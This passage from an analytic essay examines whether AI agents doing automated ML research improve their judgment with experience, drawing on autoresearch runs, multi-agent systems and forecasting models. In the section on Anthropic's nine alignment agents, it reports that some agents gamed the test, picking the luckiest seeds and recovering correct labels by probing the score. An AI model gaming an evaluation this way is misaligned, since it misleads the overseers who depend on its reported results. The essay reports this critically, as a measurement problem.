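The agent needed 5.5 experiments per kept change in the shortest run and 35 in the longest. The runs differ in hardware and model size, and the longest may have had a stricter standard for a useful change, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's judgment gets worse with practice.

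We would also expect an agent whose judgment stays the same to keep a smaller share of its changes over time. Suppose a program cycles through ten independent settings, trying a random new value for each and keeping it if it beats the current one. The first new value for a setting has a 1/2 chance of being better, the second 1/3, and the jth 1/(j + 1). On average, the program therefore keeps half of its first ten changes, a third of the next ten, and 9% of changes 91 to 100.

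The totals in the last column are close to the real counts for the first three runs, but this doesn't show that Karpathy's agent searched blindly. The number of settings is invented, and the original script was already well tuned, so random changes to it would fail more often than the calculation assumes. Still, nobody can tell from the kept share alone whether the agent has any judgment, let alone whether it is improving. A random search over the same settings would provide the missing comparison.

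Some kept changes are also luck. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reran identical training scripts with different random seeds and found that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.0007. With that much noise, if none of the 83 changes in the shortest run had any effect, the loop would still keep about four, and the score would appear to improve by about 0.0017. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a set of course notes, lists a session that went from 0.9979 to 0.9773, an improvement of 0.0206. So luck could explain about a quarter of the kept changes in a run like this, but less than a tenth of the gain.

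The changes from the two-day run also worked on a larger model. They cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (11%).

### When the easy improvements run out

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented computers, gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results. SkyPilot divides the run into five phases:

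| Experiments | Main activity | Score at the end | Gain per 100 experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–200 | Tuning the original model | 0.981 | 0.0110 |
| 200–420 | Changing the model's width | 0.977 | 0.0018 |
| 420–560 | Tuning the wider model | 0.975 | 0.0014 |
| 560–700 | Tuning the optimizer | 0.974 | 0.0007 |
| 700–910 | Trying combinations | 0.974 | almost none |

Three quarters of the gain came from the first 200 experiments. The later gains are doubtful because the agent had two kinds of GPU, and the same script scored about 0.005 better on the faster kind, which fits more training into five minutes. The score of 0.975 came from a faster GPU. If the earlier 0.977 came from a slower one, the switch could account for the whole improvement after experiment 420.

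The agent noticed the difference itself. It began to screen ideas on the slower GPUs and confirm the best two or three on the faster ones, where the ranking sometimes changed. The agent got better at choosing and checking experiments while the gain per experiment was falling, so a developer looking only at the scores would have missed the improvement.

How many improvements a researcher can still find depends partly on where they look. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target level of performance as quickly as possible. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture, while later ones relied more on changes to the optimizer and low-level GPU code. An agent that kept adjusting the architecture would have seen its success rate fall towards zero while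 many improvements remained elsewhere. Four records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, but METR considers the agents' contributions relatively shallow.

On a problem that many people have already worked on, even a small gain can take thousands of experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the speedrun contest that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. Karpathy's agent could improve its score by about 2% in a single session because it started from a script with more left to fix.

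Gao and colleagues removed this difference by giving two research systems the same starting script. One was autoresearch with a single agent, and the other was AutoScientists, their team of nine. The script was the best result from 50 earlier AutoScientists experiments, and both systems received the same list of ideas that had already failed. The single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. The team kept seven changes out of 93 and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730. (One of the seven was only a fresh measurement of the starting script.)

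The team's first improvement changed the order of two operations inside the model. The single agent never proposed this change in 100 attempts and mostly kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. Both systems faced the same remaining problems, so the gap must come from how they chose and ran experiments, or from luck, since each system was run only once. The comparison doesn't measure the slope of an experience curve, because the systems differed in organisation, not experience.

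### Nine agents on an alignment problem

Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers, from April 2026, were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked as a team from the start. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had them work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method is scored by the share of the performance gap it recovers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

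Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for others to use. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

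That comparison is biased in the agents' favor because the researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their answers against the test as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds, picked the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. A plot of this score against hours would therefore rise partly because the agents were learning about the test.

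The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on the mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

The most useful result for parallel work comes from comparing two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the first team started with a different research direction, described only vaguely, while those in the second team had no assigned directions. The first team improved much faster and finished with a better score. The agents in the second team soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions.

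Wen and colleagues tracked this crowding by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when the ideas are more evenly spread. Two raised to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular families. If seven of nine agents work on one family and the other two work on one each, the entropy is about 0.99 bits, equivalent to about two families, so the nine agents explore about as widely as two agents working on different families.

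Both teams were the same size and used the same model and tools, yet a short list of directions considerably reduced the loss from working in parallel. That loss therefore isn't a fixed property of the AI model. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried more detailed planning by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. The pool was again skewed towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded good failed when agents tried them. Planning this way means choosing most of the experiments before seeing any results.

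In the same development runs, copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked better than storing findings in a searchable database. Agents that could browse the files came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for.

Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether automated research needs taste or only diverse attempts. On a problem with a quick automatic score, diverse attempts can probably make up for some lack of taste, since the score shows which ones worked best. But this approach requires more experiments, and somebody still has to choose the directions. It also works less well when each experiment takes a month.

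### What a shared record contributes

AutoScientists has no central planner. Three of its nine agents are analysts, who study earlier results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. All nine can read the current best script, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends, and a forum where agents criticise proposals before anyone runs them. When a team within the group runs about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents discuss what to do next and may form new teams.

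Sharing makes mistakes more harmful because every agent builds on the same best script. If one agent adopts a change that scored well only by luck, later changes are all compared against a score that is too good. AutoScientists therefore retests small improvements with a second random seed before accepting them.

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on four tasks. Higher scores are better on the first three, which are biomedical, and lower scores are better on the last, Karpathy's training task.

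| Task | Full system | No discussion of proposals and results | Fixed teams | Nothing shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting a heart-related drug risk | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Binding to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system had the best score on every task, but the benefit of sharing varied widely between tasks. On the cell task, agents that shared nothing did less than half as well as the full system. On the drug-risk task they scored 0.853, the same as the full system's average over repeated runs, so sharing made no visible difference. On the training task they achieved 72% of the full system's improvement.

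On two of the four tasks, agents that shared a record but couldn't discuss it did worse than agents that shared nothing. They may have anchored on each other's early results, as single agents did with their own notes in the controlled tests. On the training task, agents with a full shared record but teams fixed in advance did no better than isolated agents. Seeing other agents' results seems to help mainly when the group can use them to divide the work.

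These are single runs, however, and the full system's score varies between runs. Three repeats on the training task ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. Gao and colleagues also tested the agents in the same teams that AutoScientists had formed for itself, but prevented them from reorganising, and the score was 0.9794. One of the three full runs did slightly worse than that, although Gao and colleagues see the result as a sign that reorganising helps.

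The comparison with a single agent has a similar problem. Starting from Karpathy's original script, AutoScientists reached a score of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while autoresearch took 65. But after 50 experiments their scores were 0.9777 and 0.9790 respectively, a gap of less than two standard deviations of the seed noise. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in the number of experiments needed to reach a given score.

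If the saving is real, parallel work can't explain it, because simultaneous experiments can't be worth more than the same number chosen one at a time by an equally good researcher. The most likely source is extra thinking. Gao and colleagues gave both systems the same number of experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens.

### Trying to estimate λ

An estimate of the parallelisation exponent, λ, needs teams of different sizes that reach the same result. Gao and colleagues ran four team sizes on the training task:

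| Agents | Agents running experiments | Experiments | Kept | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 11 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 7 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 6 | 71 | 11 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 9 | 50 | 15 | 0.9821 |

The first three teams finished with practically the same score. A team with k agents running experiments should need k^(1−λ) times as many experiments as a team with one, so

λ = 1 − ln(ratio of experiments) / ln k

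Comparing a team of one with a team of six gives a ratio of 71/51, or 1.39, and a λ of 0.82. But comparing teams of one and two gives a λ of 1.42, which is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and comparing teams of two and six gives 0.43. With only one run per team size, the noise is larger than the effect.

The experiment counts are also a problem because they cover whole runs, which can continue long after the last improvement. When Gao and colleagues ran AutoScientists with OpenAI's Codex as the underlying agent, it reached its best score by experiment 19 and did not improve on it in the remaining 81. They also report that the standard nine-agent system reached its final score by about experiment 45. Using 45 instead of 71 raises the first estimate from 0.82 to 1.07.

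A more serious problem is that the agents took turns. Gao and colleagues didn't have the resources to run them all at once, so an agent could read results that other agents would still have been working on in a truly parallel team. The experiments in a "nine-agent round" were therefore partly serial. Gao and colleagues' estimate that nine agents would finish about 3.25 times as fast as two is a projection. It matches the number of experiments divided by the number of agents, including analysts, who don't run any experiments.

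The largest team did worst, with an improvement about a fifth smaller than the others'. It also kept 30% of its changes, the highest share of the four teams, so a team can keep a high share of its changes by finding small improvements and missing the large ones. The best team size differed between tasks. On the drug-risk task, nine agents did better than two, four or fourteen. On a protein task, the score fell steadily as the team grew, from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with fourteen.

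Two other measurements resemble estimates of λ but cover only how many experiments a system completes. Gao and colleagues kept the team fixed and varied the number of GPUs. The average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. Four GPUs were 2.18 times as fast as one, which gives an exponent of ln 2.18 / ln 4 = 0.56. Adding GPUs doesn't shorten the agents' thinking time, though Gao and colleagues expect better scheduling to reduce the delay.

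SkyPilot reports that its 16 GPUs reached the best score in 8 hours, while one GPU would have taken 72. For this ninefold speedup, the same calculation gives ln 9 / ln 16 = 0.79. But the 72 hours come from a simulation. At ten experiments an hour, one GPU would run 720 experiments in that time, about the number of valid results in the real run. The simulation apparently assumes that a serial agent would need as many experiments as the parallel one, which sets the loss from choosing experiments in parallel at zero.

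SkyPilot argues that the agent also searched better when it could run experiments in parallel. With one GPU it tended to change one thing at a time, while with 16 it tested grids of 10 to 13 combinations and could see how settings interacted. It tried six model widths in one wave and saw the trend immediately. A serial agent could run the same six experiments in a row, so this advantage comes from the agent's habits rather than from parallel work itself. But if agents do have poor serial habits, comparing one GPU with 16 will make λ look higher than it is. A single agent that plans a whole wave also avoids the duplicate experiments that 16 separate agents might run.

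### The test Trammell proposes

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents a fixed period to make NanoGPT training more efficient. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then test whether better coordination tools change that size.

Researchers could separate these losses from the growing difficulty of the problem by starting every team from the same script and comparing how long each takes to reach the same score. Every team would then have made the same amount of progress on the problem. If one agent needs 160 hours and a team of sixteen needs 20, the speedup is 8 and λ is ln 8 / ln 16, or 0.75. Repeating the calculation for several target scores would show whether λ falls as the problem gets harder.

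The runs described above suggest what the test would have to hold constant:

- Every team needs the same type of GPU and the same number per agent, since a faster chip alone improved SkyPilot's score by more than hundreds of late experiments did.
- Each agent needs the same token budget, or a larger team may do better because its members think longer.
- All teams need the same rules for assigning directions and sharing results, as these made a large difference to Anthropic's nine agents. Researchers could vary them in a second round.
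- The agents should really work simultaneously, without seeing results from experiments that are still running.
- A final check on unseen text with new random seeds would remove lucky results and changes that only suit the test.

Repeated runs matter as much as controls. If the time to reach a target varies by about 40% between identical runs, comparing one run of one agent with one run of sixteen agents gives a 95% confidence interval for λ of about ±0.4. Ten runs of each would narrow it to about ±0.13. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of a NanoGPT task by 18 models, with several seeds per model. Repeated runs like these could provide a measured value to replace the assumed 40%.

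The price depends on the version of the problem. Prime Intellect's runs lasted up to eight days on eight GPUs. At SkyPilot's price of about $2.30 an hour for that type of GPU, a run of that length would cost about $3,500, so ten runs with one agent and ten with sixteen would cost about $600,000. With autoresearch's five-minute experiments, eight hours on one GPU costs about $16, and the same set of runs would cost less than $3,000, excluding the agents' own fees.

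The cheap version would mostly measure how well agents tune settings in parallel, so its λ might be too high for open-ended research.

Comparing results over a fixed period also favours large teams, because a team of sixteen spends about sixteen times as much as a single agent in that time. The "expenditure horizon" proposed by METR (2026) compares people and agents by total cost, including tokens, computing and labour. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement to NanoGPT costs $2,500 in human labour. Recording both time and money would show a developer when a larger team is worth its cost. In the example above, sixteen agents finish eight times as fast as one but use twice as many agent-hours, so the developer pays about twice as much to get the result 140 hours earlier.

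## Forecasting models and laboratory records of automated research

Forecasters have had to estimate the growth of research judgment without any measurements of it. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It simulates how AI systems first automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Once coding is automated, the speed of progress depends largely on judgment, which the group calls research taste. In the simulation, taste grows with the AI system's general capability, and the number of experiments the system has run does not directly affect it.

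### Taste in standard deviations

In the AI Futures Model, taste is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, relative to the median researcher at an AI company. A company's research effort is its taste multiplied by the rate at which it completes experiments, so doubling either has the same effect. Taste can rise further than the share of experiments that give useful results, because some useful results are worth far more than others.

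The developers assume that the best researcher in a thousand, who is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. They put AI systems on the same scale:

taste = 1.53^z

z = constant + slope × log(effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of computing that present-day training methods would need to produce an equally capable system. It rises when a developer uses more chips or better algorithms.

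In the model, AI systems replace the human researchers whose research taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average over the resulting mix. With these numbers, a system as good as the median researcher raises the company's average by only 12%. A system one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and one that matches the best researcher in a thousand makes it 3.4 times as high. A reader objected that a plain average gives too little weight to the few best people, who set the direction for everyone else. A developer replied that they had meant to change the averaging rule but had run out of time.

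The evidence behind the scale is thin. Twelve people answered a survey on how much better the best researchers are, and their answers suggest that a standard deviation is worth about the same near the top of the human range as in the middle. The formula credits researchers nine standard deviations above the median with 45 times the median researcher's taste, but nobody can run such a survey about researchers at that level. To set the slope, the developers looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures.

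Kanke's results partly support the idea that more capable systems have better taste. About 3.4 of every five experiments that GPT-6.1 Sol proposed were sound, valuable and new, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same company. But the results also suggest that taste has more than one dimension, which a single number for each system can't capture. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came up with two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in unobvious ways, yet reviewers more often recommended a larger follow-up study for proposals from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

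### The experience curve that the forecast implies

Eli Lifland, one of the developers, published results for his own settings. In his median case, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by about 19%. This is an 84% experience curve with effective compute on the horizontal axis instead of experiments.

Experiments still matter indirectly, because they lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute. Lifland calculated that if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. For a laboratory that runs experiments at a steady rate, each doubling of taste would then take 20% more experiments than the last. The table compares this with two ordinary experience curves, assuming that the first doubling takes 1,000 experiments in every case and that taste never reaches a limit.

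| Doubling of taste | Experiments needed, Lifland's median case | On a 50% curve | On an 80% curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second | 1,200 | 2,000 | 8,600 |
| Third | 1,440 | 4,000 | 74,000 |
| Fifth | 2,070 | 16,000 | 5.5 million |

The forecast is far more optimistic about the return on experiments than any factory record would justify, because every improvement in algorithms goes into the next AI system, which then chooses better experiments. This is closer to learning by research than to learning by doing, since in this model a laboratory's taste in experiments improves only when it trains a new system. A million experiments would not improve taste without a new system, but ten times as much computing for training would improve it by 77%, even with no experiments.

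In 38% of Lifland's simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In those simulations, better taste alone would keep accelerating research until it approached a physical limit.

### Whether faster experiments should speed up taste

One reader of the forecast pointed out that coding agents already let researchers run many more experiments, and that quicker feedback should help them develop taste sooner. The reader asked whether the model allowed for this. It does not, because its formula ties taste to effective compute alone. Another critic proposed the stock model described earlier, in which judgment builds up from observed experiments and goes out of date as the research frontier moves.

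The AI Futures Project agreed with the second critic that one could separate the stock of taste from its rate of growth, but thought this probably wouldn't change the results much. The critic replied that the forecast is, to a first approximation, a forecast of exploding taste. The critic was 90% sure that if the developers held taste fixed, progress would stay fairly rapid but run into diminishing returns.

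Lifland's own estimates support the critic's point here. If a shortage of relevant experience halved the rate at which taste grows with effective compute, each doubling of research speed would take almost three times as long as the one before, instead of 20% longer. Takeoff would then be slow rather than rapid.

A slope based on other skills may already include the time it takes to acquire experience, because AI systems also needed experience to pass through the human range in those skills. But AI developers had large collections of human examples for many of those skills, whereas researchers rarely write down which experiments they rejected and why.

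The critic also guessed that taste is "basically gone" after roughly a thousandfold change, apparently in the scale of data and models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the guess applies to effective compute and "basically gone" means 5% remains, taste currently loses about 8% of its value each month. If automation made progress ten times as fast, taste would lose more than half its value each month, so an automated researcher would have to replace its experience much faster to keep its judgment at the same level.

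### Drawing experiments from a pool

Lifland had earlier written a simulation that represents taste differently. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with random times for design, programming, running and analysis, and a random gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ten research teams choose from the pool. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one that offers the largest gain relative to the researchers' time it takes, so a team with a taste of 1 chooses at random.

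To illustrate how this differs from the AI Futures Model, suppose the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every experiment takes the same amount of researchers' time. If the median researcher has a taste of 1, the best researcher in a thousand needs a taste of 6 or 7 to get 3.7 times as much from a typical choice. To get 45 times as much, a team would have to draw about 8,000 experiments, most of the pool. Taste has steeply diminishing returns in this simulation because no team can do better than the best experiment available.

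When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the gain raises effective compute, which then speeds up design, programming and analysis according to a schedule that Lifland set by hand. Taste has no such schedule, so a team that has completed a thousand experiments draws no more candidates for the next one than it did for the first.

Each team can run at most three experiments at once, so the ten teams never run more than thirty. An experiment brings the same gain whether it runs alone or alongside others, so running experiments in parallel loses no information. The cap resembles Trammell's ceiling on useful copies. Lifland noted that the cap should probably rise over time.

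### Better judgment counted as extra copies

Forethought simulates what happens after AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, while the computing power for experiments stays constant. It converts every improvement in AI systems, including better judgment, into an equivalent number of extra copies, so it doesn't model taste separately. If a smarter system speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, Forethought counts that as a doubling of the software.

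The result depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought starts with an estimate of r from the history of computer vision and adjusts it several times. The last column repeats these adjustments, assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth only as much as doubling the number of copies.

| Step | Forethought's r | r if better capabilities add nothing extra |
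| --- | --- | --- |
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More capable systems are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | 2 |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 3 | 1.5 |
| No larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Easier improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The second step determines whether the final estimate is above or below 1. For this step, Forethought used a factor of 2, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. As a check, it also estimated r from gains in running efficiency alone and got a value between 1 and 2. But that estimate leaves out the last three reductions in the table, and applying them would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6.

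Forethought gives r a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and warns that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influence its results. It estimates a chance of about 60% that automated research compresses more than three years of AI progress into one. The estimate does not account separately for the experience of the AI systems. If a system's judgment improved while it ran experiments, the improvement would count as a gain in software, just as one from a better training method would.

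### Assumed values of λ

Forecasters must also decide how much extra copies add. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and assumes that labour accounts for half of software progress and computing for the rest. Doubling the number of researchers therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

Its example of full automation shows how different copying and speed are. An AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast, while the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, because thinking faster involves no parallel penalty. Together they give a factor of 15. (The simulations use a more cautious median of 8.)

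METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. It does not treat research taste as a separate skill, on the grounds that early taste is continuous with the planning that coding requires, and it ignores later changes in taste. In the model, research depends on human labour and computing power. As AI systems automate a share f of the tasks, people move to the remaining ones, which multiplies the labour on each by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour, but diminishing returns reduce the effect.

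| Forecast | Exponent on parallel labour | Basis | Effect of 100 times as much parallel labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model | λ = 0.5, for coding only | Default setting, in a model where many values are intuitive guesses | 10 times as much effective coding labour |
| Lifland's earlier simulation | No exponent, but a cap of three running experiments per team | A simplification that Lifland expected to relax | Not modelled |
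| Forethought | λ = 0.6, or 0.3 after allowing for labour's share | Median assumption, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for the combined figure | 4 times the pace of progress |
| METR | About 0.1 to 0.35, with no separate λ | Educated guesses from other forecasts and from asking around | 1.6 to 5 times the pace of progress |

The similar values for λ are weak evidence that the true value is near 0.5, because the forecasters know one another's work and METR partly based its ranges on other forecasts. λ is also hard to estimate from historical data. Forethought estimates r by dividing the growth of software by the growth of research inputs. That ratio combines λ with the rate at which improvements get harder to find, so a higher λ with faster-growing difficulty would fit the same history.

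These exponents also describe how much work a larger staff gets done, whereas an experience curve for judgment would have to show how much an AI system learns from, for example, a thousand experiments that it chose before seeing any of the results. The closest equivalent in the AI Futures Model is a separate exponent of 0.65 on computing for experiments, under which a hundred times as much computing counts as 20 times as much. But this exponent affects only research output, so two laboratories with the same effective compute would have AI systems with the same taste, even if one had run its experiments in series and the other in a single batch.

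One of the developers agreed that the model should ideally have different parallel penalties for AI systems and people. Kanke's teams provide limited evidence about parallel judgment. Each team had two proposers, a critic and a lead, all instances of one model. On average, a team cost more than a single researcher but did not propose measurably better experiments.

METR's simpler forecast includes no separate growth in taste, yet its median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, and most of its simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The forecast covers little of what would happen after that, and METR acknowledges that superhuman taste could make the later stages faster. An experience curve for taste may therefore have little effect on when automation arrives but a large effect on what happens afterward.

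### What the laboratories have recorded

AI companies have far more experience with automated research than any outside group, and they publish some of their own measurements. According to company reports that Kanke cites, agents now produce a large part of the code at these firms and help staff run more and more experiments. These reports cover the horizontal axis of an experience curve, but for the vertical axis the companies would need to show how good the agents' choices are.

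In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is a large change in how Anthropic works, but the index doesn't measure how often Claude's experiments succeed. Managers may hand over more research because agents have become cheaper or easier to supervise, even if the agents choose experiments no better than before.

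Anthropic also introduced new Claude models over those months. A simple example shows how replacing models can imitate learning. Suppose a laboratory uses three models in turn, and none of them learns anything from its experiments:

| Model | Total experiments when it retires | Experiments per useful result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 20 |
| Second | 4,000 | 10 |
| Third | 16,000 | 5 |

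The three points lie exactly on a 71% curve, although experience contributed nothing. A laboratory could check for this by plotting its results separately for each model. If results improve only when a new model arrives, the improvement comes from training. If they also improve between releases, the agents may be learning from their notes, though the people assigning the work may also be learning what to delegate.

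Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to produce the ratings for the index. The jump from under 1% to 26% is hard to explain by lenient ratings alone, but this method makes smaller changes difficult to interpret, especially if the rating model also changes.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) comes closer to measuring judgment, with a test of Claude on cases where researchers had taken a wrong turn. These cases are useful because the better choice is now known, but they can't show by themselves that an AI system has better judgment than the researchers. If a researcher and an AI system each made the right choice 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, the system would still be right in 70% of the cases the researcher got wrong, and the researcher in none. A fair comparison would also include the researcher's good decisions, some of which the system would have got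 wrong. If a later Claude model did better on the same cases, the gain would again reflect a new model, however many experiments Anthropic had run in the meantime.

OpenAI's measurements mostly concern work that people have already defined. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If people supplied judgment that the agents lacked, the success rate would overstate what the agents can do alone.

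In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. A flat success rate on a fixed set of tasks would count against rapid learning. But if a company gives its agents harder tasks as they improve, their success rate can stay the same while their judgment gets better, just as a scientist's success rate can fall as the easy problems run out.

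Kanke reports that METR, an outside evaluator, examined the risks from agents inside four frontier AI laboratories in 2026 and saw no sign that any of them let agents decide research agendas or budgets. This is compatible with Anthropic's index, because an agent can lead a project that a person chose. A company might keep such decisions for people out of caution, so the finding doesn't show that agents would choose badly.

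Leaving the research agenda to people affects what the agents can learn. The agents' records contain thousands of decisions about settings and code, with results within hours, but few or none of their own decisions about which line of research to fund. They could still study the agendas that people set and how those turned out, though a large laboratory makes only a handful of such decisions a year.
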